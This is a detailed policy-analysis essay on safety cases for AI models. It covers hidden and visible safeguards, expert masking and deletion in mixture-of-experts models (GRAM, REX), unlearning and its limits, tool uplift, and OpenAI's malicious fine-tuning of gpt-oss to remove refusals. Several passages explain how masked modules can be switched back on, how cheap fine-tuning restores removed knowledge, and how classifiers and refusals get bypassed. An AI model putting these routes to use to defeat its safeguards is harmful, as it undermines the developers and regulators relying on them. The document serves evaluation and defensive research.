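Users had no practical way to check the hidden safeguard. Suppose Fable 5 answers 2% of requests poorly through ordinary mistakes. Out of 100,000 requests, about 2,000 would get a poor answer for that reason and 30 because of the safeguard. A user could not tell which was which, and even a large customer would struggle to confirm the 0.03% figure from its own records. People knew about the safeguard only because Anthropic had disclosed it in a 319-page document.

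Hidden steering could also mislead people who test models for safety. An outside group that measured Fable 5's skill at AI research might have recorded a low score and concluded that the model lacked that skill, when Anthropic was suppressing it. Anthropic could avoid this mistake by testing Mythos 5 without the safeguard, but most outsiders had access only to Fable 5.

The visible version fixes part of this. Users can now count how often the safeguard blocks their own harmless requests, and testers can discard the answers that came from Opus 4.8. But neither group can see how many requests the safeguard missed, the figure a safety case depends on. To estimate it, someone needs permission to attack the safeguard and, for comparison, a version of the model without the safeguard.

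## Experts and modules that can be taken out and put back

Refusals, classifiers and steering all leave dangerous knowledge in the same weights as the rest of a model's knowledge. If a developer could gather that dangerous knowledge in one part of the model, they could give approved users the complete model and everyone else a version without that part. Mixture-of-experts (MoE) models look well suited to this because they already consist of many separable parts.

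### How a router chooses experts

An ordinary language model uses nearly all its weights on every token. In an MoE model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and uses eight at a time, plus one that is always on. Leaving out the one that is always on, the layer's output is

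$$y=\sum_{i\in\text{TopK}(r(x))}g_i(x)\,E_i(x)$$

- *x* is the list of numbers that represents the token, and *r*(*x*) contains the router's scores, one for each expert.
- TopK(*r*(*x*)) is the set of the *K* experts with the highest scores.
- *E_i*(*x*) is the output of expert *i*, and *g_i*(*x*) is the weight it gets. The weights add up to 1.

Suppose a layer has four experts, *K* is 2, and the router's scores are 2, 1, 0 and −1. The layer uses experts 1 and 2. Expert 1's weight is *e*² ÷ (*e*² + *e*¹) = 0.73, and expert 2's is 0.27. If expert 1 outputs 10 and expert 2 outputs 20, the result is 0.73 × 10 + 0.27 × 20 = 12.7.

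The developer masks expert 1 by setting its score to minus infinity before the layer picks its top two. The layer then uses experts 2 and 3, and if expert 3 outputs 40, the result is 25.4. Expert 1 has not changed, so anyone who removes the mask gets exactly 12.7 again.

### Why switching experts off rarely removes a subject

Ordinary training rarely produces one sub-network for biology and another for law, although the word "expert" suggests that division. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, gave three open MoE models exam questions from nine subject areas. For any two areas, an average of about 87% of the experts that ranked highest for either one ranked highest for both. In the layers they describe in detail, a group of two to five experts received between 30% and 70% of the router's total weight, averaged over all the subjects. Those experts handled words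 such as "which", "suppose" and "the", while biomedical terms and chemical symbols went to many different experts depending on the context.

Masking the busiest experts in a single layer of one model reduced its share of correct answers from 39% to between 3% and 12%, and the model often gave no answer. The experiment did not compare this with masking other experts, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result suggests that a developer who wants to remove biology from an ordinary MoE model would break the whole model by masking the busy experts, and would remove only small parts of the subject by masking a few of the others.

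*The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) partly contradicts this. It finds some experts in the middle and later layers that closely resemble subject specialists, including one for legal citations, although an expert in citations still holds very little knowledge of the law.

Training can produce a clearer division. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) restricted all the tokens in a document to one shared pool of experts, for example 32 out of 128, while other documents could use other pools. Groups of experts formed around topics such as health or US politics, without anyone labelling the subjects. When the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for a subject, accuracy fell by about one percentage point, compared with more than ten for a standard MoE model.

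They suggest that a developer might make biomedical experts available only in some settings. However, their experiments kept a subject's experts and discarded the rest, while a safety case needs a test that removes the subject's experts and keeps the rest. A model that can do biology with a quarter of its experts may still be able to do some biology with the other three quarters.

Safety behaviour can depend on a minority of experts. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) identifies the experts that successful jailbreaks activate disproportionately, and gets the best balance of safety and usefulness by modifying about 10–15% of the experts in each layer. Removing experts, for example to save memory, changes which ones the router can use and could accidentally weaken refusals. Tests of the complete model would not reveal this.

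### Choosing in advance where knowledge goes

Developers can also assign subjects to parts of a model before training starts. *DEMix Layers* (2021) gave each expert one subject and measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts text worse. Average perplexity on a subject was 18.2 with its expert on, 28.5 with it off, and 30.6 for a model that had never trained on the subject. Switching the expert off therefore removed most, but not all, of the benefit of that training.

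*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that controls which weights each piece of text can change. Training normally adjusts every weight. Gradient routing blocks some of these adjustments, so that text on a chosen subject mainly changes one designated part of the network, which the developer can later delete.

An experiment with the word "California" shows why this might work better than filtering. Cloud and colleagues routed only that word to a single number in the model's internal signals. After training, words such as "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento" were also tied to that number, although the researchers had not routed them. The researchers call this absorption. If it also happens with dangerous subjects, what the model learns from documents that a filter would miss may end up mostly in the part that the developer deletes.

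*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refines the method into selective gradient masking (SGTM). Text labelled as dangerous changes only a small set of dedicated weights. Some of the text labelled as safe trains the model with those weights switched off, so that it learns to work without them. All other text trains every weight. After training, the developer sets the dedicated weights to zero. In a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, 144 million Spanish tokens were left unlabelled. The other weights picked up only as much Spanish from them as an ordinary model would learn from about one million tokens.

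They also removed biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Training it to predict biology articles as well as an unfiltered model took 92 million tokens of biology, the same as for a model trained with a strict data filter. A model treated with RMU, the unlearning method described earlier, took 13 million. But the model is so small that, by the calculation used for filtered models, training on 92 million tokens costs less than a dollar. It was also too small for a meaningful WMDP score, so the result covers predicting text, not answering questions.

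### GRAM

In July 2026 Roland and colleagues presented GRAM, short for gradient-routed auxiliary modules. It is not an MoE model, because it has no router that learns which modules to use. The developer decides, as follows:

1. **Add modules.** Each layer gets a large core that is always on and one small module per sensitive subject. In the main experiment, an 800-million-parameter model had modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for a company's private code.
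2. **Train on sensitive text.** A batch of virology papers runs through the core and the virology module. Training always updates the module but updates the shared weights only half the time.
3. **Train on general text.** The core always runs and learns. One time in five, a randomly chosen module runs and learns too, so that the core works about equally well with modules on or off.
4. **Choose what to switch on.** After training, the layer's output is the core's output plus the outputs of whichever modules the developer has enabled.

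With four modules, a single training run yields 16 combinations. Roland and colleagues compared five of them with separate models trained on filtered data, which together took five times as much computing to train. GRAM came close to the filtered models at every size from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, although the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes.

The setting in step 2 involves a trade-off between removing knowledge and keeping general performance. In tests on children's stories, never letting the sensitive text change the shared weights gave a compute ratio of 0.69 on the removed themes, where a lower ratio means less knowledge. Always letting the text change those weights improved the model's general performance but raised the ratio to 0.89, and fine-tuning then raised it to 0.97.

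GRAM has a clear advantage over filtering when labels are missing. With half the training data unlabelled, the compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A filter treats unlabelled virology as ordinary text, whereas GRAM seems to absorb much of it into the virology module.

The evidence on recovery is thinner. For the sensitive subjects, Roland and colleagues fine-tuned each model on 512 passages, about half a million tokens, which they describe as a limited adversary. The main attack in *Deep Ignorance* used roughly 600 times as much text. Roland and colleagues also used the same sample for every model size, although the larger models had trained on more data. From their figures, the sample was about a fifth of the smallest model's training text on each subject, but only about 0.2% of the largest model's. The larger models may therefore have resisted recovery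 better partly because the attack on them was weaker. Roland and colleagues expect that more data would recover more of the capability.

They have not tested whether the separation survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant.

A simpler method did nearly as well in the main comparison. It trains a model on filtered data, freezes it, then trains a small add-on for each sensitive subject. The frozen model was never trained on the sensitive data, so a developer who released it without the add-ons would be releasing an ordinary filtered model. But the add-ons worked less well when several were on at once, and the method handled missing labels no better than filtering did.

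### REX

GRAM needs a new training run from the start. In October 2026 Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, presented REX, which works on a finished MoE model whose knowledge is already mixed together:

1. **Copy experts.** REX counts how often the router picks each expert for hazardous text and for general text. In every layer it copies the eight experts with the largest difference, and then weakens the originals by multiplying them by a factor between 0.3 and 0.7.
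2. **Separate the training.** Hazardous text can change only the new experts, and general text only the original ones, with the new experts masked. Both can change the router, and extra penalties push it to send hazardous text to the new experts and to keep general text away from them.
3. **Delete the new experts.** This is the excision step. The developer keeps the deleted experts.
4. **Clean up.** A round of RMU suppresses hazardous knowledge that remains in the rest of the model.
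5. **Put the experts back and fine-tune.** The developer trains the complete model to follow instructions, keeps it for approved users, and deletes the experts again to make the public version.

"Relocating" overstates what happens in step 2. In four of the six experiments, including the one on Qwen3.5 and biology, the new experts did not learn during this step. They remained copies of existing experts, apart from a little random noise, while the original experts and the router changed.

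Jin and colleagues tested REX on Qwen3.5, Google's Gemma 4 and a scientific model called Intern-S2. These are the WMDP biology scores before step 5's fine-tuning:

| Version of the model | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| New experts deleted, no cleanup | 62.9% | 64.3% | 70.2% |
| New experts deleted, then cleanup | 32.4% | 29.6% | 33.6% |
| Experts put back after the cleanup | 80.8% | 61.9% | 71.0% |

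Putting eight experts per layer back into Qwen3.5, with no further training, raised its score from 32.4%, little better than guessing, to 80.8%, close to the original model's score. But deleting those experts without the RMU cleanup had left the score at 62.9%, so the other weights still held a good deal of biology knowledge, and RMU caused much of the final drop.

On Intern-S2, putting the experts back raised the score to only 61.9%. The complete model had scored 79.4% before the cleanup, so RMU had also damaged something that the new experts depended on. Ordinary fine-tuning of the complete model later raised the score to 78.6%.

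Removing the experts also makes the model less useful to legitimate users. Qwen3.5's score on the biology and health subjects of the general exam fell from 86.9% to 66.9% after excision and cleanup, while its score on the other subjects fell from 81.7% to 79.0%.

### What REX's persistence result shows

Jin and colleagues describe REX as the only method they tested whose removal survives later fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data raised the biology score of a Qwen3.5 model treated with REX from 32.4% to 42.8%, and that of one treated with RMU alone from 44.1% to 78.3%.

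However, the two models were fine-tuned differently. The RMU model and the other rivals were fine-tuned directly, while with REX the developer fine-tuned the model with the hazardous experts attached and then deleted them. Jin and colleagues explain that the router sends related text to those experts during fine-tuning, so deleting them removes much of the hazardous capability that returns. This is useful for a developer's own training before release, but someone who downloads the public model has no hazardous experts to attach and delete.

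One of their control experiments comes much closer to the stranger's position. They took the model from step 4, with the experts already deleted, and fine-tuned it directly on the same data:

| What they fine-tuned | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model after the same RMU cleanup | 78.8% | 81.0% | 71.5% |
| Model without the new experts | 63.0% | 64.6% | 55.7% |
| Complete model, experts deleted afterwards | 42.8% | 55.0% | 41.3% |

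Without the experts attached, Qwen3.5's score recovered from 32.4% to 63.0% after fine-tuning. The fine-tuning data had no life-science section, so it can hardly have taught the model that much biology, and most of the recovered knowledge must already have been in the model. On Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2, the scores ended almost exactly where deleting the experts had left them before the cleanup. Fine-tuning seems to have undone RMU, as in earlier studies, but not the deletion.

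The deletion does have a lasting effect. After direct fine-tuning, all three models scored about 16 points lower than with the same RMU cleanup and no deletion. In cybersecurity, all three started between 51% and 59% and ended at about 36%. These results are better than RMU's alone, but at 63.0% in biology, Qwen3.5 still had about two-thirds of its original margin over guessing.

This recovery would also be cheap. Qwen3.5's full name indicates that it uses about 3 billion of its 35 billion parameters for each token. At the prices used earlier, training on 250 million tokens would cost about $15 in computing, but MoE models are harder to train efficiently, so a real run could cost several times as much.

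Jin and colleagues did not fine-tune the final public model from step 5 after deleting its experts, so nobody knows how far its 42.8% would rise if a stranger fine-tuned it. They also did not fine-tune any released version on hazardous biology, which is how researchers attacked filtered models. The 63.0% came from fine-tuning on data that was not meant to restore biology, and a deliberate attack would probably do better. There is therefore evidence that REX's removal survives the developer's own fine-tuning, but the closest test they ran of a stranger's fine-tuning suggests that much of the removal does not last.

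### Masked in a file, masked on a server, or deleted

Masking and deleting can give nearly identical test results. Jin and colleagues compared them on two of their cybersecurity models, and the WMDP scores differed by less than half a percentage point. A regulator who sees only the scores can't tell which method the developer used, even though the two methods need very different safety arguments.

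If a developer releases a file in which a setting masks the hazardous experts, anyone who has the file can change the setting. With REX on Qwen3.5, changing it would raise the biology score from 32.4% to 80.8% without any training data. GRAM is just as easy to reverse, since Roland and colleagues restored performance on a subject to the ordinary model's level by raising its module's contribution from zero to one. The safety claim would rest entirely on users not finding or changing the setting.

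A mask on the developer's own server is much stronger. Users can only send text, and no wording can switch on a module that the server has disabled for their account. This is an advantage over a classifier, which has to judge every request and can misjudge some. Roland and colleagues argue that the mask gives better assurance against jailbreaks, although their experiments measured prediction and fine-tuning and did not test jailbreaks. The claim depends on the server applying the right mask to every account, on the checks that decide who gets full access, and on nobody stealing the weights. It also requires that the modules left on contain little knowledge of the subject, because a jailbreak could still extract whatever remains.

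If the developer deletes the experts before release and keeps them secret, no setting in the public file can bring them back. Deletion withholds the capability in those experts but only suppresses anything left in the other weights. The claim then depends on how much an attacker can recover from the public file by fine-tuning, and how hard it is to teach the model the rest. To establish this, a developer would have to take the exact file it plans to release, fine-tune it on hazardous text, and compare the result with a model that never learned the subject.

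The deleted experts also have to stay secret, and they are easy to copy. One module in the 800-million-parameter GRAM model has 49.2 million parameters, or about 100 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter. The experts that REX added to Qwen3.5 would be at most about 2.2 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. If someone leaked them, anyone with the matching public model could reattach them, and the developer could not undo the leak.

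Deletion protects a model only if its complete version has never been public. Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 were already available for download when Jin and colleagues worked on them, so an attacker who wants the deleted biology knowledge can use the originals.

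## Tools, search and documents supplied at run time

A language model draws on both its weights and the text it is given, called the context, so the context can supply knowledge that the weights lack. Even if a developer filters virology out of the training data, or removes the expert modules that hold it and guards them well, a user can still paste a virology paper into the prompt, and the model can read it.

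Software can also add to the context automatically. With a search tool, the model writes a query, a program runs it and inserts the results, and the model continues. The same loop lets a model run code or call a specialised program, such as one that predicts how a mutation will affect a protein. A model that repeats this loop many times is an agent, and the software that organises the repetitions is its scaffolding.

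How much this helps depends on what the model lacks:

- **Facts.** If a model doesn't know the temperature at which a chemical breaks down, one sentence from the right document fills the gap completely.
- **Skill.** If a model can't tell which of two conflicting laboratory protocols is wrong, a textbook may help only a little. Worked examples in the prompt, or scaffolding that checks each step, may help more.
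- **Equipment.** No amount of reading lets a model measure a sample, and few models can do long calculations reliably from memory. A laboratory robot or a calculator can do these things for a model that knows very little.

Filtering and unlearning mostly remove facts, which are the easiest of these to put back.

### The argument that unlearning can't control behaviour

Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024) argue in *UnUnlearning* that removing knowledge from a model can't by itself stop the model from using it. They use "ununlearning" for cases where a user supplies, through the prompt, knowledge the model has forgotten or never learned.

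Their example is about animals. A model knows six basic features: ears, eyes, a tail, being big, being striped and galloping. Anything with ears, eyes and a tail is a cat, a big striped cat is a tiger, and a big striped thing that gallops is a zebra. The developer then removes the concept of a tiger perfectly. The model still needs "big" and "striped" to recognise zebras, so a user can explain that a tiger is a big striped cat, and the model can reason about tigers again. In symbols, if *M* is the original model, *M̂* is the model after unlearning and *X̂* is the forbidden material, then

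$$M(\hat X)\approx\hat M(\text{prompt}+\hat X)$$

A better unlearning method would not help, because the example already assumes a perfect one. The developer could also remove "big" and "striped", but then the model could not recognise zebras. In a realistic case, the developer would have to remove school chemistry to be sure of removing bomb-making. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers also need filters that check requests and answers for forbidden content. They accept that these filters have limits too, since an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts.

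The paper is conceptual, with no experiments, and its example favors its argument. A user who already knows what a tiger is can define it in one sentence, but someone who could write out a whole dangerous procedure in the prompt would have little left to learn from the model. The argument is strongest where the model can work out a great deal from a short description, and weakest where the missing knowledge consists of thousands of measurements and much practical experience. The approximate equality in the formula also assumes that the model reasons well from something it has just read, which some models do much better than others. The proposed remedy works only for hosted models.

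### An open-book exam for filtered models

O'Brien and colleagues tested the idea on the filtered models from *Deep Ignorance*. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from 1,000 abstracts of the biology papers they had used for fine-tuning attacks. Each question was meant to have one right answer that an expert would know without the abstract, and to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract but trivial with it. The models answered the questions twice, once without any abstract and once with the relevant abstract in the prompt.

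The filtered models did little better than guessing on the closed-book exam, but almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book exam. O'Brien and colleagues show the accuracies in a bar chart without exact figures. They suggest that the small remaining gap may exist because the best answers draw on memory as well as the supplied text.

Adding circuit breaking, the scrambling method described earlier, made the filtered models much less likely to answer correctly, even when they were given the answer. But no model withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with the open-book exam. Testing each attack separately can therefore make a pair of defences for an open-weight model look stronger than it is.

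The open-book exam is good evidence that a filtered model can use a fact it is given, but much weaker evidence about a whole project. O'Brien and colleagues compare the exam to a search tool that works perfectly, since every prompt contained the right passage and nothing misleading. A real project might need fifty papers, some of them wrong. However, the exam tested small models that had not been trained to follow instructions or use tools, and current models would presumably make much better use of what they read.

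### Whether filtering is pointless if the model can search

One side of the dispute holds that filtering dangerous material out of the training data achieves little once a model can look that material up. To stop the model from using what it finds, a developer needs classifiers, or training that prevents it from reasoning about the subject. If those safeguards work, filtering seems unnecessary.

O'Brien and colleagues gave the opposing argument in a footnote in 2025. Anyone who can give a model a search tool can also use the search tool themselves, so the model probably adds little. What matters for misuse is the difference

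$$P(\text{success}\mid\text{person, search, model})-P(\text{success}\mid\text{person, search})$$

and a model that has to be handed every document may hardly raise the first probability above the second. On this view, finding the right papers, choosing between them and understanding them is much of the help that a knowledgeable model would have given, and filtering leaves that work to the user.

Kyle O'Brien, one of the paper's two lead authors, withdrew this argument in autumn 2026. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* (O'Brien, 2026), he describes it as "over-indexing on the chatbot era of Summer 2025". He notes that he knows how to code and still gets enormous help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock. He now thinks that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe, that aggressive filtering may work for a time but will fail as models improve, and that his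 paper may have been too optimistic.

I find the retraction partly convincing. The footnote's argument depended on a person doing the searching and the model only reading. An agent can search, discard bad results and try again, so it spares a novice most of the work that was supposed to be a safeguard for the filtered model. But O'Brien's example is about coding, where a program usually either runs or fails, so the agent can check its own work. An agent that reads conflicting papers about a pathogen often has no such check, and a model that never learned the subject may be worse at noticing which paper is wrong. Some dangerous knowledge is also unpublished, so a search tool can't find it.

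A direct test would compare how well two models complete a long task using the same agent software and search tool, where the models differ only in whether their developer filtered the training data. If the filtered model did just as well, the filter would add no protection for that task. The *Deep Ignorance* models are a matched pair of this kind, but they are too weak to work as agents.

A filter can still help when a hosted model has good classifiers, because classifiers miss some requests, as AISI showed with Fable 5 within hours, and a filtered model has less to reveal when they do. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the open-book result for hosted models, because a company could train one filtered model and let only trusted users connect it to a database of sensitive biology. This resembles withholding a module, except that the company withholds documents instead of weights.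 It protects little if untrusted users can get the same documents through ordinary web search.

### How much tools add

The standard early estimate comes from Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. To compare improvements as different as a calculator and a better prompt, they converted each into an amount of training compute. If a model trained with compute *C* performs as well with a tool as a model trained with a larger amount *C*′ performs without it, the tool's compute-equivalent gain is *C*′/*C*.

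"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" estimates how much more training compute would produce the same improvement as techniques such as tool use. One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters trained to use a calculator, a search engine, a question-answering system, a translator and a calendar. It beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on tests of facts, arithmetic and dates. GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the tools helped Toolformer as much as a more than 20-fold increase in training compute would have. Teaching it to use them took only about 0.1% of its original training compute. In another example, GPT-3.5 with scaffolding beat GPT-4 with a basic prompt on a set of programming problems. The paper estimates that this was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 10-fold, although the scaffolding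 used about 80 times as much compute per problem.

Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and had little confidence in any single estimate. Each gain also applies only to the tasks the tool helps with, whereas more training improves a model at nearly everything. Although the models are now very old, the conclusion about cost still matters because many organisations that cannot afford to train a leading model can afford to attach a tool to one. The *International AI Safety Report* later summarised the review as a roughly fivefold gain for less than 1% of the original computing.

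The more recent *DRYLAB-Bench* (2026) deals with a dangerous subject directly, scoring the biosecurity risk of language models that design mutations. The overall risk score rose by about a third, from 0.359 without tools to 0.475 after several rounds with biological design tools. The tools helped much less when they did not measure the property that the model was trying to improve.

Models that scored lower without tools tended to gain more from them (correlation −0.42). *DRYLAB-Bench* interprets this as models converging on a ceiling set by the tools. Part of the correlation may be an artefact, because a model that scores low by bad luck on the first test will tend to score higher on the next one even if the tools don't help. But if the pattern is real, it weakens inability arguments, because the models that look safest without tools would be the ones whose scores are the poorest guide to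 what they can do with tools.

Other studies test agents without isolating what the tools contribute. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three tasks that need both biology and programming, including writing code to operate liquid-handling laboratory robots. Every agent did better than the median human expert on all three. The agents were strongest where they could rely on published knowledge and well-documented protocols, and weaker where they needed new reasoning. This fits the distinction between facts and skill, though it doesn't show whether the agents remembered the published material or looked it up. *Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (2026), which tests how well language models use protein design tools, suggests that leading models can reduce the expertise needed for significant parts of designing a viral protein.

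AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 drew on two years of tests of leading models. Better access to tools consistently raised scores in AISI's cyber tests, according to *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*, a summary by the trade association techUK. Agents that could search or run code were also becoming more useful for biological design. GPT-4 Turbo's jump in exploiting software flaws, described earlier, also came from better tools and instructions.

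Much of the older evidence about dangerous capabilities doesn't cover tool use. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that most earlier biology tests used a single question and so measured the model's knowledge. WMDP is one such test. A score near 25% supports the claim that a model lacks knowledge of the subject, but a safety case also needs to show that the model can't do the task with the tools people will give it.

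### Naming the tools in the claim

Suppose a company releases an assistant without web access in March, and testers find that it can't help with a dangerous task. In June the company adds web search. The weights are the same, and the March results are still accurate for the system that was tested, but they no longer describe the product. Connecting the assistant to another model can have the same effect, for example if the second model designs proteins and the assistant can explain and run it. A safety case therefore has to state which tools and models the system may use, and the developer has to review the case whenever that list changes.

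Such a list is easier to write than to enforce. The developer decides which tools the assistant gets on its own website, but customers who connect their own software to the model can attach any tool, and the developer sees only the text that passes back and forth. Even on the website, a user can copy an answer into another program and paste the result back. The testers who got a working exploit with Fable 5.1's help did something similar when they got the missing part from a weaker model. Unless the developer can detect and block this, the tests should include every relevant tool that the expected attackers could get. Tests of open-weight models must include these tools, since users choose all the tools themselves.

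Goemans and colleagues already ask for much of this in their template for an inability argument. To measure a model's best performance, testers would usually give it tools such as a web browser, build scaffolding around it and fine-tune the model until further effort on any of these brings little improvement. They would also test agents separately from people chatting with the model, because a technically skilled attacker could build an agent that is more capable than the attacker chatting with the model.

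### Allowing for improvements after release

Testers can include only the tools that exist when they run the tests. Davidson and colleagues therefore suggest a safety buffer, in which a developer introduces protections before a model reaches the level that seems dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that models become dangerous when their training takes 10²⁶ calculations. If later tools could be worth five times as much training, protections should start at 2 × 10²⁵, and if they could be worth twenty times as much, at 5 × 10²⁴. A model trained with 10²⁵ calculations needs protection under the second assumption but not the first, and the estimates from 2023 are compatible with either. The buffer has to be large enough to still work when someone builds a good tool, but not so large that it restricts many harmless models.

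Buhl and colleagues limit the problem by making the claim expire. Their sketch of a safety case includes a buffer for one year of expected improvements in scaffolding and prompting, and the developer must write a new case once improvements exceed it. This requires someone to track improvements. Goemans and colleagues suggest watching public rankings of agents and technical forums, but warn that people who find an improvement may have reasons to keep it secret. To compensate, they would set the danger threshold cautiously.

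This can work for a hosted model, because the developer can test it again with each new tool and withdraw it if necessary. With open weights, the developer can write a new safety case after a year, but can't withdraw copies people have already downloaded if the new case fails. Goemans and colleagues say only that such a release may need more foresight and more thorough work on possible risks.

A stricter version of the open-book exam would provide some of that foresight. Experts could give the model every relevant program and the best documents they can find, already sorted and checked, and then set it the whole task. If the model still failed by a wide margin, better search alone would be unlikely to change the result, because no search tool is likely to do better than the experts. New scaffolding or a new specialised program could still change it. *ABLE* recommends testing agents' basic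 abilities instead of their use of particular tools, since tests tied to particular tools go out of date quickly. But in *DRYLAB-Bench* the benefit depended heavily on how well the tool fitted the task, and the effect of a program that nobody has written yet would be hard to predict from a general test.

O'Brien would rather have models that can neither learn a dangerous subject nor reason about it when someone supplies the documents. He thinks this will take new science, not just more of the known techniques. Circuit breaking is an early attempt to prevent the reasoning, but fine-tuning quickly undoes it. A method that withstood fine-tuning would also stop honest biologists from using the model to read papers in their own field, unless the developer gave them a different version.

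## What developers and regulators accept as grounds for release

A company that publishes a model's weights can no longer control the model's safeguards or the tools people attach to it. OpenAI and Thinking Machines, an American AI company, both accepted this when explaining why they released open models. Neither claimed that its safeguards would hold. They argued that the model was not dangerous enough to withhold, even without safeguards (an inability argument), or that it added little to what people could already download (a marginal risk argument).

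### OpenAI's attack on its own model

When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025, it accepted in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that attackers could make the model more harmful and that testing should cover the ways they might feasibly modify it. Developers of earlier open models had mostly reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that refusal rates measure the released version, not what an attacker could turn it into.

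They therefore attacked gpt-oss themselves, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data on the dangerous subject and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without making it less capable. Then they trained it to be as good as possible at biology and, separately, at hacking.

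For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser and gave it several sets of expert questions. Early experiments had shown that it was furthest behind human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they also had another model, o3, insert errors into real protocols for gpt-oss to find. They compared the result with o3, a hosted OpenAI model, and with three open models:

| Test | Task | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
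|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Multiple-choice questions on unwritten know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Find the error in a protocol | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Gryphon | Written answers on the stages of making a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference |
| TroubleshootingBench | Diagnose faults in 52 unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

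On the Gryphon test, the released model scored zero because it refused every question, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert baseline of 20%. A developer who tested only the released version would have learned almost nothing about the risk.

The cyber training achieved much less. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag exercises, but its score on a harder set changed by no more than the margin of error. Without hints, it failed every exercise in five simulated networks. The model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and most of its failures were general ones such as wasting time or giving up too early. They estimate that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but repeated attempts on a live system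 would probably attract attention.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability in either field. In biology, High means a model gives novices meaningful help to create known threats, beyond what they could get otherwise. This inability argument is about practical help rather than knowledge, since gpt-oss-120b does well on WMDP's biology questions. OpenAI also made a marginal-risk argument, noting that another open model already scored about as well on most of the biology tests.

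The comparison was cautious in that Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open models. Those models' worst-case abilities are therefore probably higher than their scores suggest, and the advantage of gpt-oss is probably smaller.

Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they also did not test whether an attacker could train the model on the documents missing from its training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, whose biology data OpenAI had not reduced in this way, and suggest that extra biology text might therefore bring an attacker no quick gains. But halving a dataset is very different from removing a subject, so this is weak evidence about what the filtered documents would add.

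### Outside review and an unpublished threshold

OpenAI asked several outside groups to criticise its method before it ran the final tests. One was METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations, of which OpenAI counts nine as adopted. The review led to improvements, including the training data on faulty protocols and a corrected version of ProtocolQA. But it was narrow, because OpenAI would consider only changes it could make within 14 business days. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over what METR published.

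METR's main remaining concern was the High threshold. OpenAI placed gpt-oss below it partly because o3 was below it and gpt-oss was mostly weaker than o3. But o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all but ProtocolQA. If o3 was just below the threshold, a small error in the tests could put gpt-oss above it. OpenAI told METR that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology but did not share them, so outsiders cannot tell how much room for error there was.

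METR was also not asked about attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the weights.

### Inkling and the argument from no added risk

Thinking Machines released Inkling on 15 July 2026. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 975 billion parameters, of which 41 billion are active for each token. In Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), the company describes refusals as "shallow" and cites the work by Arditi and colleagues on removing them with a single direction. It tested Inkling in three ways:

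- Its own staff tested the model on dangerous knowledge, on whether it could apply that knowledge in realistic settings, and on broader misuse.
- Four outside organisations had early access. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in weapons and cybersecurity, while Scale AI, Handshake AI and Apollo Research covered general misuse, vulnerable users and loss of control.
- A fine-tuning study tried to bring out the model's worst-case capabilities.

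Thinking Machines concluded that releasing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that posed by existing open models. It accepts that matching those models is not enough by itself, because a new model can make the same ability easier to use, so it also considered Inkling's handling of images and sound, how easily people could customise it, and how accessible it was. The hardware is a modest obstacle at most, since the compressed version runs on eight H200 chips, which would cost about $40 an hour to rent at the earlier rate of $5 per chip-hour.

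According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026), testers estimated the model's hidden capability using variants with refusals suppressed, which is the right kind of test for an open release. The card gives scores for how well the released model refuses, but only a conclusion about the variants' capability. Readers therefore have much less to check than in the work of Wallace and colleagues, who published their attacker's budget, types of data and comparisons, allowing critics to dispute each step.

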